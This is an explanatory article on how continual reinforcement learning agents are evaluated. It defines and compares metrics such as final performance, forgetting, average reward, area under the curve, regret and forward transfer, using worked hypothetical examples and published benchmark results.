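# Evaluating continual reinforcement learning agents: online versus final performance, runtime budgets and step limits

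## How a continual reinforcement learning test is run

Continual reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error and keep learning while their tasks or surroundings change. The organisers of the 2026 Continual RL workshop trace the field to the computer scientist Mark Ring's dissertation, and they still list metrics and experimental protocols among the topics they want new work on. These programs are hard to evaluate partly because they can do well in more than one sense. A program may collect a lot of reward while it learns but perform poorly at the end, or the reverse, and either result can change with the number of steps or the amount of computation the experimenter allows.

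### The parts of an experiment

The *agent* is the program that chooses actions, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. In one environment step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that rates the outcome. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action, given what it has observed. In most current agents, a neural network computes the policy, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's weights so that rewarding actions become more likely. Because the agent receives rewards only for the actions it takes, it also needs *exploration*, which means sometimes trying actions it has not yet learned to prefer.

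Most experiments divide the interaction into *episodes*, which are separate attempts at a task. For example, a robot arm might have 200 steps to push a block to a mark. A *reset* then puts the arm and the block back into a starting position for the next attempt. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. The experimenter also chooses the agent's *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the agent's weights.

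### Learning that does not stop

The ordinary way to use reinforcement learning is to train one policy until it is good, freeze it, and deploy it. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call this isolated learning, because the system learns nothing new after deployment. This is sensible for some problems. An agent that has mastered Go can stop learning, as Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They define a problem as continual if the best agents for it never stop learning.

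To define "never stop" precisely, Abel and colleagues treat every agent as searching through a set of simpler behaviours, such as those a given network can produce with different weights, and switching between them as experience comes in. An agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like one member of that set forever. In a continual problem, none of the best agents does this. The definition doesn't specify which measure of reward makes an agent "best", so it doesn't settle what an experimenter should measure. The measure could be long-run average reward or a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less.

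An agent that keeps learning needs both *stability*, the ability to keep what it has learned, and *plasticity*, the ability to learn something new. The two conflict in a neural network because the same weights serve old and new tasks, so an update that helps with the current task may damage an earlier skill. Freezing the weights would give perfect stability but no plasticity. An agent could also replay its entire past or keep a separate model for every task, but Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that storage, model size or computation then grows without limit. For this reason, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, consider scalability, the capacity to learn many tasks with limited resources, alongside stability and plasticity.

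### Separate tasks or one unbroken life

Experimenters build change into a test in two main ways. The more common is a task sequence, in which the agent trains on one task after another in a single run. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) defines a task as a stationary decision process, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each outcome. The rules therefore change only between tasks. This is artificial, but it lets the experimenter go back and test the agent on any earlier task, or compare it with another agent trained on that task alone.

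In the other design, the agent runs continuously in a changing environment. Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025), in *The Cell Must Go On*, based such a test on the online game Agar.io, which has constantly changing dynamics and no episodes. They object that adding task switches to an episodic environment mostly captures abrupt changes. In the strictest version, which Meinert and colleagues favour, the agent gets no task labels, no signal that anything has changed and no resets, and it updates throughout.

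Resets help an agent by restoring used-up resources, undoing its mistakes and rescuing it from states it could not leave by itself. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that falls over cannot stand up again. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports tests of four standard algorithms without resets, in five simulated worlds chosen to have no such dead ends. The algorithms still had serious trouble. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, the agent explored too little and stayed within a small region of poor states.

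*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of resets on a different kind of agent, language models that use software tools. Three models were given the same tasks and graders under two conditions: a fresh session for every task, or one session of up to 40 tasks in which the conversation and the agent's own files carried over. The weights stayed fixed, so any change in performance came from the accumulated history. With fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro were almost level on one set of assistant tasks, at 70.9% and 70.1% success. In persistent sessions, DeepSeek v4 Pro lost between 5.3 and 6.3 percentage points on each of three task sets, while GPT-5.4 stayed within 0.3 points of its fresh-session level on average, a difference that a test with a reset after every task would have missed. The saved files could preserve errors as well as useful work. One agent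 wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts and kept using it, without fixing the fault, in later tasks.

Results from one continuous run are harder to interpret than results from a sequence of tasks. In one experiment that Meinert and colleagues review, the objects that earned rewards changed over time, and the agent was not told when. The rate of reward showed how well the agent adapted, but not whether it remembered an old preference or quickly relearned it. With a task sequence, the experimenter can test memory directly.

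### One run from start to finish

In *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, including hammering, closing a tap and closing a window, and then goes through the same ten again. Each of the twenty phases lasts 1 million environment steps, for a total of 20 million. At every step, the agent receives 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal, and outputs four numbers that move the arm and the gripper.

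The network starts phase 1 with random weights. For the first 10,000 steps the arm moves at random to gather varied experience, and after that the current policy chooses the actions. The agent stores its past steps in a *replay buffer* and learns from examples drawn from it, making 50 learning updates for every 50 steps it takes. Each episode lasts 200 steps and begins with the objects in new random positions. A phase therefore contains 5,000 attempts at the task.

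At step 1,000,000 the task switches. The network's weights carry over, but the software empties the replay buffer and the arm again moves at random for 10,000 steps. The software also gives the agent a separate output layer for each task, so the agent does not have to detect the switch. Wołczyk and colleagues found that practice on a task sometimes gave little advantage when the same task followed, and they traced this to the emptied buffer and the random restart. When they kept the buffer, or used the existing policy to explore, the advantage grew.

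Training pauses every 20,000 steps for a probe, in which a frozen copy of the agent attempts every task in the sequence ten times. An attempt succeeds if the object ends up within a set distance of its goal. The score does not include the more finely graded reward used in training. With twenty tasks, ten attempts each and 200 steps per attempt, a probe takes 40,000 steps, twice as many as the training between probes, and none of them count towards the 20 million. Probe results are also noisy. If an agent truly succeeds half the time, an estimate from ten attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.16, and for some measures Wołczyk and colleagues average five successive probes.

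Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *CORA*, a collection of task sequences drawn mostly from video games, also test ten episodes per task, but on their Procgen games they probe every 250,000 steps and plot a moving average over 20 probes. That average spans 5 million steps, the length of a whole phase in that sequence, so a brief collapse after a switch could barely show in the curve. The Procgen probes also test generalization, because the agent trains on 200 levels of each game but is tested on levels drawn from the full range the game can generate.

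Powers and colleagues concede that an agent in the real world would not pause to be tested, but they defend the practice as a useful tool that simulation makes possible. Khetarpal and colleagues, however, find test phases that forbid learning somewhat unnatural, because nobody can test a human that way. They also see a problem with sequences that visit each task only once. Nothing in the agent's experience suggests that an old task will return, and no reward encourages it to stay in practice, yet the final test measures how well it performs the old tasks. A low retention score may therefore reflect the lack of a built-in preference for remembering, and the agent may have pursued the reward it was offered quite well.

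The run ends at step 20 million and takes about 100 hours on a machine with eight processor cores. Because chance strongly affects the results, Wołczyk and colleagues typically repeat the run 20 times with different random seeds.

### The table of scores

The probes yield one curve per task, p_i(t), which gives the success rate on task i at step t, between 0 and 1. If there are N tasks and each phase lasts Δ steps, phase i runs from step (i − 1)Δ to step iΔ, and the run ends at T = NΔ. The curve for task i covers the whole run, including the steps before the agent starts training on that task and after it stops.

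Taking only the probes at the ends of phases turns the curves into a table. For three tasks it looks like this:

| Probe at the end of | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | p_1(Δ) | p_2(Δ) | p_3(Δ) |
| Phase 2 | p_1(2Δ) | p_2(2Δ) | p_3(2Δ) |
| Phase 3 | p_1(3Δ) | p_2(3Δ) | p_3(3Δ) |

The table's diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds each task's score at the end of its own training phase. Entries below the diagonal show how well the agent retains earlier tasks after later training, and entries above it show how well the agent does on tasks it hasn't trained on yet. The bottom row gives the finished agent's score on each task. Pan and colleagues write these entries as p_{i,j}, the score on task j after training on tasks 1 to i. *TSN-Affinity* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from recorded data, has a table of this form for a robot arm that learns to reach,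 then to push, then to pick up and place an object. The entries are average returns, and the paper's summary measures use only those on or below the diagonal.

The table leaves out what happens between the ends of phases, such as the *stability gap*, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins and then partly recovers. Meinert and colleagues note that testing at the end of each task can miss this gap. Even the full curves do not show the reward the agent earned during training, because each probe tests a frozen copy of the agent. Measuring that reward requires logging the training episodes themselves.

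### What an experimenter can limit

The length of a phase limits the number of environment steps, and so how much experience the agent gets. Learning updates, computation, memory and clock time can still vary when that limit is fixed. The agent adjusts its weights in each learning update, and it may make many or few updates per step. Computation is the arithmetic needed to act and update, and it grows with the size of the network and the number of examples in each update. Memory includes the weights and any stored experience. Clock time depends on all of these and on the hardware.

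Methods that train for the same number of environment steps can differ greatly in memory use, computation and running time. Wołczyk and colleagues compared several methods with a fine-tuning baseline, an agent that trains on each new task with no protection against forgetting. One method kept all 20 million steps of experience and drew 512 examples for each update instead of the usual 128. It took 2.2 times as long as the baseline to run the same number of environment steps.

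### Two imaginary agents

Real curves are noisy, and a simpler case allows anyone to work out the scores by hand. Suppose there are three tasks with phases of 100,000 steps, so that Δ = 100,000 and the run ends at T = 300,000. Two agents go through the sequence once. The *quick agent* learns each task in the first fifth of its phase and loses it as soon as the phase is over. The *retentive agent* needs the whole phase, never gets beyond 0.8, and never forgets. Let u be the number of steps since the start of a task's own phase. The success rate on that task is then:

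| | Before its phase | During its phase | After its phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agent | 0 | u / 20,000 until u = 20,000, then 1.0 | 0 |
| Retentive agent | 0 | 0.8 × u / 100,000 | 0.8 |

A probe at the exact end of a phase counts as part of that phase, so the quick agent still scores 1.0 on task 1 at step 100,000 and loses that score immediately afterwards. At step 110,000, a tenth of the way into phase 2, the quick agent succeeds in 50% of attempts at task 2 and none at task 1, while the retentive agent succeeds in 8% of attempts at task 2 and 80% at task 1.

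## Scoring what the agent can do at the end

The most common score for a continual agent is its final performance, the average of its scores on all the tasks in the sequence when training ends. The experimenter runs one last probe after the final environment step and averages the success rates, which form the bottom row of the table of scores.

### Final performance and forgetting

Wołczyk and colleagues define the average performance at step t as

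P(t) = (1/N) × [p_1(t) + p_2(t) + … + p_N(t)],

where p_i(t) is the success rate on task i and N is the number of tasks. Final performance is P(T), the value at the end of the run. In the example of the two imaginary agents, the quick agent ends the run with perfect success on task 3 and none on tasks 1 and 2, so its final performance is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33. The retentive agent succeeds in 80% of attempts at every task and scores 0.80.

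An agent that had never learned tasks 1 and 2 would also score 0.33. To tell the two cases apart, Wołczyk and colleagues measure forgetting, the drop in a task's score between the end of its own phase and the end of the run:

F_i = p_i(iΔ) − p_i(T).

They report the mean over all tasks, F. For the quick agent, F_1 and F_2 are both 1 and F_3 is 0, so F is 0.67. The retentive agent loses nothing, so its F is 0. A negative F_i means the agent improved at task i after that task's phase ended, which researchers call *backward transfer*.

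The last task always has a forgetting score of zero, because its phase ends when the run does. Some researchers therefore leave it out and divide by N − 1. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a paper on adapting robot policies to new tasks, and *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both define forgetting this way. Under that rule, the quick agent's forgetting rises from 0.67 to 1.00. With twenty tasks, a mean of 0.73 rises only to 0.77. *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also subtracts in the opposite order, so a drop in performance gives a negative score.

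### Forgetting compared with what?

In CORA, Powers and colleagues repeatedly test the agent on ten episodes per task during a run and smooth the results. Because their software runs asynchronously, the tests fall at slightly different steps in each run, so they interpolate every run to the same steps before averaging over seeds. The scores are returns, which can be far larger in one game than in another, so they divide forgetting on each game by the largest return the agent reached on that game during the run.

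The 2021 version of CORA also uses a different baseline for forgetting. For each pair of an earlier task i and a later task j, it takes the agent's largest score on task i at the end of any phase before phase j, and subtracts the agent's score on task i at the end of phase j. It then divides the difference by the largest return and multiplies by 10 to make the tables easier to read.

Suppose an agent scores 0.6 on task 1 after phase 1, improves to 0.9 during phase 2, and falls to 0.5 during phase 3. Continual World's formula gives a forgetting score of 0.1, because it compares 0.6 with 0.5. CORA's compares 0.9 with 0.5, a drop of 0.4, which becomes 4.4 after the division and the scaling. Using the largest earlier score captures the loss of improvements made after a task's own phase, but it can also count the same loss twice. The quick agent gets a score of 10 for losing all of task 1 in phase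 2, then another 10 for phase 3, although it lost nothing more. Noise also biases the score upward, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to lie above the true score, so even an agent that forgets nothing will tend to show some forgetting.

Pan and colleagues list other starting points in use, including the score before any training, which matters for agents that already have skills. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trains robot models that can already do some tasks they have never practised, and tests the finished model on tasks held out from the sequence. *Dream to Remember* compares the adapted robot with the original policy, including on tasks that never appear in the sequence. Without such a test, F would be zero for a robot that kept every task in the sequence but lost many of its original skills.

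F_i also depends on only two moments, so it is the same whether the agent lost the skill at once or just before the end. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which teams of agents cook soup in a series of kitchens, averages the drop over all the probes after a task's phase. It expresses each drop as a fraction of the score at the end of the phase, counts improvements as zero, and gives early losses more weight than late ones.

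*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as how much the agent's choice of actions in situations from an old task changes after it trains on a new one. The definition doesn't use scores, so an agent that found a different but equally good way to close a window would count as having forgotten something even if its success rate had not changed.

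### The Continual World results

Wołczyk and colleagues took their tasks from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm. They chose ten that were neither too easy nor too hard to learn in 1 million steps, and ordered them so that some tasks would help with the next one much more than others. The full sequence, CW20, goes through the ten tasks twice, and a shorter version, CW10, goes through them once. They tested seven continual learning methods and a fine-tuning baseline with 20 seeds each. Three of the methods represent the main approaches to reducing forgetting.

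*Elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC, makes important weights harder to change. After each task, it estimates how strongly the agent's choice of actions depends on each weight, using 2,560 examples from the replay buffer. During later tasks, it adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

λ × Σ_k I_k (θ_k − θ_k*)².

Here θ_k is the current value of weight k, θ_k* is its value at the end of the previous task, I_k is its estimated importance summed over all past tasks, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

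*PackNet* gives each task its own part of the network. When a task ends, PackNet keeps the weights that matter most for that task (5% of the network in CW20), retrains them on data the agent has already collected, and freezes them. Later tasks can use the frozen weights but can't change them. PackNet requires the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current task at test time.

*Replay* methods keep old experience and train on it again. The simplest version here, Perfect Memory, never empties its replay buffer, so its updates mix old and new examples.

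| Method | Final performance | Forgetting | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The last column is useful because forgetting is the score at the end of a task's own phase minus the score at the end of the run. Adding final performance to forgetting gives the average score at the end of each task's phase, which measures how well the agent initially learned the tasks. Some newer papers report this number separately. *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls it average plasticity, and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it mean finetune accuracy.

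Fine-tuning learned the tasks almost as well as PackNet, at 0.78 against 0.80, but then forgot nearly everything. Its final score was 0.05, equivalent to complete success on one task out of twenty. On CW10 it scored 0.10, also equivalent to one task. PackNet kept what it learned and did better than an agent trained on all ten tasks at the same time, which reached 0.65 at best. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that differences in the size of the tasks' rewards hurt simultaneous training.

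Perfect Memory has a forgetting score of only 0.07, close to EWC's 0.02, but its final performance is 0.12 against EWC's 0.60. It had little to forget, because it averaged just 0.19 at the end of each phase (last column), and it lost about a third of that. It lost 0.56 on the first task, 0.29 on the second, and no more than 0.07 on any of the other eighteen, most of which it barely learned. An agent that never moved the arm would get a perfect forgetting score of 0, the same as the retentive agent. Forgetting is therefore informative only alongside final performance or the score at the end of each phase.

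The table can't show how forgetting varies across tasks. EWC's mean forgetting of 0.02 comes almost entirely from the first task, hammering, where its success rate fell by 0.38. On most other tasks, its forgetting was indistinguishable from zero.

Wołczyk and colleagues also looked for backward transfer. They counted only improvements, setting every decline to zero, and got averages between 0.00 and 0.04. They attribute these to chance in the test episodes. PackNet's result supports this explanation, because it scored 0.03 (90% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.04) even though its weights for old tasks are frozen and it cannot improve on those tasks. Setting declines to zero stops random gains and losses from cancelling out, and running more seeds does not remove the resulting error. The signed forgetting score does not have this problem, and PackNet's is 0.00.

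### Later results

Replay can still work on the tasks where Perfect Memory failed. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) tested *behavioural cloning*, which uses old data differently. At the end of each phase, the agent saves a small sample of situations together with the actions its policy prefers in them. During later phases, a penalty discourages it from departing from those preferences. Behavioural cloning reached a final performance of 0.83 on CW20, while Perfect Memory reached 0.09 in the same experiments. Perfect Memory repeats the whole reinforcement learning update on old data, including the update to the *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward. The 2021 and 2022 experiments both suggest that making the critic serve old tasks as well as the new one seriously harms performance. The best version of cloning,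 ClonEx-SAC, scored 0.87. It also tries out its old policies at the start of each new task and explores with the most successful one.

*Mastering Continual Reinforcement Learning through Fine-Grained Sparse Network Allocation* (2025) reports 95% success on CW10, 9% above ClonEx-SAC, for a method that, like PackNet, reserves parts of the network for particular tasks. The two methods performed about equally on CW20, but the paper notes that ClonEx-SAC has an advantage there because it already has saved data and a policy for every task by the second pass. PackNet scored 0.82 in these tests, in line with its 2021 results.

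Scores from different papers are not always easy to compare. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar sequence of twenty Meta-World tasks, but none of its methods succeeded consistently at pulling a stick or placing an object on a shelf. Each task appears twice, so every method scored close to zero on four of the twenty entries and could not average much more than 0.8. In 2021, fine-tuning's success rate fell by 0.67 on the first stick task and 0.54 on the first shelf task, so it must have reached at least those levels. The 2025 paper suggests that the discrepancy may come from a difference in how the underlying learning algorithm was programmed. The tasks have changed too. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) notes that Continual World used the first version of the Meta-World tasks, while its own experiments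 use the third.

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* also shows how PackNet can lose a skill without its forgetting score rising. In a sequence of tasks based on the video game Space Invaders, PackNet did well on the first tasks, then fell to very low success at the end of their phases. PackNet removes weights at that point, and if retraining does not repair the damage, the agent keeps a poor policy for the rest of the run. Continual World's formula measures forgetting from the end of each task's phase, after the damage, so the loss lowers final performance but is not counted as forgetting.

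MEAL applies Continual World's average to cooperative cooking. A score of 1 is the best a single cook could do, and good teams can exceed it. On the easiest kitchens, Tomilin and colleagues found the same order as in Continual World: 0.05 for fine-tuning, 1.00 for EWC and 1.75 for PackNet. A-GEM is a replay method that stores old examples and alters any update that would make the agent worse on them. It scored 0.07 in Continual World, hardly better than fine-tuning, but 1.17 in MEAL, slightly above EWC though within the margin of error. A-GEM forgot much more than EWC in MEAL (0.41 against 0.02), but it had learned enough in each kitchen to end up level with EWC.

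### Choices behind the number

Continual World measures success rates, which *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* observes keeps the tasks' different reward scales out of the average. But an arm that leaves the object just outside the permitted distance scores the same as one that never touches it. Returns preserve such differences, but a task with large rewards can dominate the average unless the experimenter rescales it. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) measures the return over the last 20 episodes of each task and divides mean forgetting by the improvement from the initial to the final reward. If the agent barely improved, the divisor is close to zero, so even a small loss can produce a very large forgetting score.

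**How the frozen agent acts.** In Continual World, the policy network gives an average action and a spread around it. During a probe, the agent can draw its action at random from that spread, as it does in training, or always take the average. Wołczyk and colleagues draw at random, and found that it made little difference except for slightly smoother curves. The number of test episodes probably matters more. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) tests each CW10 task 100 times instead of ten. For an agent that succeeds half the time, that cuts the standard deviation of the estimated success rate from 0.16 to 0.05. The paper's scores aren't comparable with Continual World's, because its robot learns from recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and error.

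**Familiar or new situations.** An agent can remember the levels it trained on and still do badly on new ones, so a low final score on new levels may not be due to forgetting. On Dodgeball, one of the Procgen games, Powers and colleagues found that a replay method called CLEAR did worse on unseen levels than on its training levels. They also found a large gap between training and test performance on all the tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, where the agent trains on easier versions and is tested on harder ones.

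P(T) weights all tasks equally, even if some would be needed more often than others. A score of 0.5 can mean that the agent succeeds half the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. In CW20, hammering counts as both task 1 and task 11, with a separate output layer for each. If an agent forgets how to hammer and relearns it in phase 11, it gets no credit for that on task 1, because the test for task 1 still uses the old output layer.

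The order of the tasks also affects the result. When Wołczyk and colleagues shuffled CW10 and kept the same settings, EWC's final performance fell from 0.66 to 0.46 in one new order and 0.48 in another. PackNet stayed between 0.82 and 0.87, so it still ranked above EWC, but the gap roughly doubled.

The final score depends on when the run stops. If the two imaginary agents had stopped after one phase, the quick agent would have won by 1.0 to 0.8. After two phases it would have lost by 0.5 to 0.8, and its score falls again with every further task. Testing at the end of a phase also favors the quick agent, because it has just finished learning the latest task. If the experimenter added a fourth task and stopped 2,000 steps into it, the quick agent would succeed in a tenth of its attempts at that task and in none at the others, for an average of 0.025. The retentive agent would score 0.60.

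One remedy is to average over several stopping points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* averages each task's scores at the end of its own phase and of every later phase, then averages over tasks. The quick agent gets 1/3 for task 1, 1/2 for task 2 and 1 for task 3, or 0.61 overall, and the retentive agent stays at 0.80. The quick agent's score nearly doubles because the average includes its scores on tasks 1 and 2 from before it forgot them.

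An average within one run can't show what would happen in a longer one. On a different sequence of thirty tasks, Wołczyk and colleagues found lower scores than on CW20, but the same two methods led, PackNet at 0.70 and EWC at 0.44. Tomilin and colleagues used a much longer sequence to compare EWC with Online EWC, a variant in which the importance of old weights gradually fades. After 10 kitchens, EWC scored 1.60 and Online EWC 1.55. After 100, EWC had dropped to 0.23 while Online EWC was still at 1.45. EWC's penalties had accumulated until the network could hardly learn anything new, a problem that did not show up in the test after ten kitchens.

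## Scoring the agent while it learns

Measures of final performance and forgetting leave out how well the agent performs while it is learning. If a robot's job is to keep a house clean, it should keep the house clean while it learns as well as afterwards, so a useful score has to include its early mistakes.

Researchers use two kinds of progress curve, which are easy to confuse. A probe curve plots the scores of frozen copies of the agent tested throughout training, while a final test gives only the last of these scores. A reward curve plots the reward the agent receives as it learns, including during exploration, so it is the only one of the two that measures online performance in the strict sense.

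### Frozen copies and the learning agent

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines a score of each kind for robots that practise for long stretches without resets. At every step t, the learning algorithm produces an action a_t to take and a policy π_t, its best estimate so far of how to do the task. The action need not come from π_t, because the agent may be exploring.

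*Deployed policy evaluation* scores the policies. If J(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π from the task's usual starting positions, and π* is the best policy, the score is

D = Σ_t [J(π*) − J(π_t)],

summed over all the steps of training. A lower D is better. In their experiments, Sharma and colleagues estimated J with a probe of ten attempts after every 10,000 training steps. They left out J(π*), which is the same for every algorithm, and plotted J(π_t) alone. Minimising D then amounts to maximising the area under that curve.

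*Continuing policy evaluation* scores the actions:

C = lim (h → ∞) of (1/h) × E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_h].

Here r_t is the reward at step t and E is the expected value. A higher C is better. The policies π_t do not appear in the formula.

One of the tasks shows how much the scores can differ. A robot arm has to close a door and earns a reward of 1 on every step when the door is shut. To practise again, it must first open the door, which earns nothing. Sharma and colleagues found that a standard algorithm failed every test at the end of training, yet its average reward over training was 0.37, so the door was shut 37% of the time. A method that also learns to undo the task passed every final test, with an average reward of 0.33. With only five runs each and standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08, the two averages are indistinguishable. Sharma and colleagues explain that the standard algorithm has an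 incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward.

Published scores can have misleading names. CORA's main curves are probe curves, although they are called "continual evaluation", and Powers and colleagues describe the procedure as offline evaluation. The curves in both CORA and Continual World belong with deployed policy evaluation.

The difference between a probe and the agent's own behaviour is easiest to see at the start of a phase. In Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues probe only the learned policy, so the curve omits the first 50 training attempts, which the arm makes at random. The omission is small, since these are 1% of the attempts in a phase.

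Turning exploration off for scoring would matter more for an agent that never stops exploring. In an experiment by Abel and colleagues, the agents choose a random action on 15% of steps throughout. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any random action ruins the attempt. An agent that had learned the task perfectly would score 100% in a probe with exploration turned off, but only about 20% (0.85^10) while learning.

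If the environment keeps changing, the score of a frozen copy of the agent also depends on how long the test lasts. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents in their Agar.io environment with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and saved the policies after 32 million and 48 million steps. When they ran the saved policies without further learning, performance collapsed over time in the harder versions of the game, where conditions change more, but not in the easier ones. A shorter test could have ended before the collapse.

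### Average reward over a lifetime

In practice nobody can run an agent forever, so experimenters replace the limit in C with the average over the h steps they have:

r̄(h) = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_h) / h.

Scoring the agent while it learns requires only a log of its rewards. The experimenter doesn't need resets, task labels, frozen copies of the agent or a second agent for comparison, so the score works even when the agent has only one continuous run.

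Abel and colleagues used average reward to compare an agent that keeps learning with one that gradually stops. Their grid world switches at random among ten versions with different walls and rewards, and the agent cannot see which version is active. The chance of a switch is 0.001 per step, so a version lasts about 1,000 steps on average. Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and corrects the estimate after every step. One kept the size of its corrections fixed, while the other shrank them towards zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with fixed corrections earned more reward. Average reward weights each version by how often it occurred, so Abel and colleagues did not have to choose which version to test, as they would have with a probe.

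An agent that fails for its first million steps and is perfect afterwards has the same infinite limit C as one that was perfect from the start. Its finite average r̄(h) is lower at every h, but the gap shrinks as h grows. Slow learning adds only a finite amount to the sum D, but an agent that settles slightly below the best policy adds a little at every step, so its D grows without limit. When the experimenter stops calculating C and D at the end of training, the length of the run determines how much the early steps count.

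Most learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times its value. Continual World uses γ = 0.99. If an experimenter scored the whole run that way from the first step, a reward at step 1,000 would have a weight of about 0.00004, and rewards from nearly all of the agent's life would barely affect the score. Sharma and colleagues point out that discount factors would have to be much larger than usual to keep later rewards relevant. Mohamed and colleagues train their agents on discounted rewards but score them on the plain sum, which is also common with Atari games. They consider average reward arguably the more natural objective for a task that never ends, but the algorithms for discounted rewards are much more mature.

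An average reward is hard to interpret by itself. In the door task it is the fraction of time the door was shut, but in Agar.io it is the average change in the agent's mass, and a reader can't tell from that whether the agent played well. The next three scores use success rates, which are easier to interpret.

### Area under the curve

For a task sequence, the usual summary of learning is the average success rate on each task during its own phase. Wołczyk and colleagues write it as

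AUC_i = (1/Δ) × ∫ p_i(t) dt, from t = (i − 1)Δ to t = iΔ.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". Dividing by the phase length Δ keeps it between 0 and 1.

The quick agent averages 0.5 during its 20,000-step climb and 1 for the other 80,000 steps of a phase, so its area is

(0.5 × 20,000 + 1 × 80,000) / 100,000 = 0.90.

The retentive agent's performance rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 over the whole phase, so its area is half of 0.8, or 0.40. Each agent gets the same area in all three phases. The retentive agent led in final performance but is far behind here because the area doesn't include performance on old tasks.

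These figures are also the agents' online success rates if they act the same way in training as in probes. Suppose instead that the quick agent explores on one training attempt in ten and always fails on those attempts. The area under its probe curve would still be 0.90, but its online success rate would be 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81.

A slow learner can have the same area under the curve as an agent whose performance peaks at a lower level. An agent that failed every attempt for 60,000 steps and then succeeded in all of them would score 0.40, the same as the retentive agent, which never succeeds in more than 80% of its attempts.

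An experimenter who estimates the area from probes must also choose how far apart to space them. With a probe every 20,000 steps, the quick agent scores 1.0 in all five probes of a phase, so averaging them gives 1.00 instead of the correct 0.90. The retentive agent's probes average 0.48 instead of 0.40. Adding a probe at the start of the phase and joining the points with straight lines gives the exact answers here, but only because these hypothetical curves are made of straight lines. In Continual World, the 50 probes in a phase provide 500 test attempts at the current task. The training log has 5,000 attempts and requires no extra environment steps, though it includes the effects of exploration.

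### Regret

An area of 0.40 leaves open how much better the agent could have done. *Regret* is the accumulated gap between the agent's score and that of a stated comparison agent. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, use it in Continual Bench, a test in which a simulated robot arm learns six tasks set out around one table. They define

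Reg(w) = (1/w) × ∫ [1 − p_c(t)(t)] dt, from t = 0 to t = w,

where c(t) is the task the agent is training on at step t. The 1 stands for an imaginary agent that succeeds at every task from the moment it appears. The formula therefore requires no comparison run, but it does require a score with a known maximum and a record of which task was active.

When phases are equally long, this regret is 1 minus the average area under the curve. The quick agent's regret is 0.10 and the retentive agent's is 0.60. The retentive agent's ceiling of 0.8 accounts for 0.20 of its regret, and the time it takes to reach that ceiling accounts for the other 0.40.

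Liu and colleagues introduce regret as a measure of online performance, but p is the success rate of the agent's policy from the task's starting positions, so strictly speaking p describes a frozen copy of the agent rather than the agent as it learns. The difference is probably small for the agent they propose, since it chooses its actions by planning and has no explicit exploration.

No learner can match a comparison agent that already knows every new task. The quick agent loses the equivalent of 10,000 steps of success in each phase, so its regret per step is 0.10 after three phases and would still be 0.10 after three hundred. In more common kinds of machine learning, regret per step shrinks to zero as the agent gathers information. According to *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025), it typically persists in continual learning because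 limits on computation also limit how much information the agent can use in its decisions.

### Forward transfer

Forward transfer measures how much faster or slower an agent learns a task after earlier tasks than from scratch. Wołczyk and colleagues calculate it as

FT_i = (AUC_i − AUC_ref) / (1 − AUC_ref),

where AUC_ref is the area for a reference agent that trains on task i alone. They report the mean over all tasks. The experimenter needs a separate reference run for every different task, which adds to the cost.

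The formula is a rescaled area under the curve. For a given task AUC_ref is a fixed number, so subtracting it moves the zero point and dividing by 1 − AUC_ref changes the unit. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as the reference, and 1 means it succeeded from the very first step. Rearranging gives

FT_i = 1 − (1 − AUC_i) / (1 − AUC_ref).

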